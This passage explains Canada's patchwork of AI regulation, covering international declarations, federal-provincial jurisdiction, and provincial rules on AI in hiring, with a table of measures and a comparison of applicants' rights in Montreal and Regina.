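Ottawa has also turned to international agreements. In November Canada joined an AI safety declaration, which Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* says has no means of enforcement. On 3 December, Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* reported that Carney and AI Minister Evan Solomon were promoting a "global technology stability board". A treaty would not settle who has jurisdiction within Canada. In a 1937 ruling that Pelletier cites, the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council,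 then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck down federal labour laws passed to carry out international conventions. Ottawa could sign the conventions, but only the provinces could pass laws to carry them out on matters within provincial jurisdiction.

Some provinces are meanwhile writing their own rules. Kervin (2026), in *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*, reports on a November bill that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances. Ontario has required larger employers since January 2026 to state in public job postings whether they use AI to screen applicants. For the hiring tool, the main measures are these:

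| Measure | Level | Status | Effect on hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights laws | Federal and provincial | In force | Ban discriminatory hiring, with or without software |
| Law 25 | Quebec | In force | Gives applicants rights when a decision is fully automated |
| Job-posting rule | Ontario | In force | Makes larger employers disclose AI screening |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal | In force as policy | Covers many federal departments, not private employers |
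| Bill C-34 | Federal | Tabled June 2026 | Not aimed at hiring tools |

An applicant's rights therefore depend on where she applies. If software alone rejects her for a job at a shop in Montreal, she can demand the reasons and ask a person to review the decision. At a shop in Regina, she could still file a human rights complaint, but federal privacy law does not cover applicants to most private employers, and Saskatchewan has no general privacy law for the private sector.
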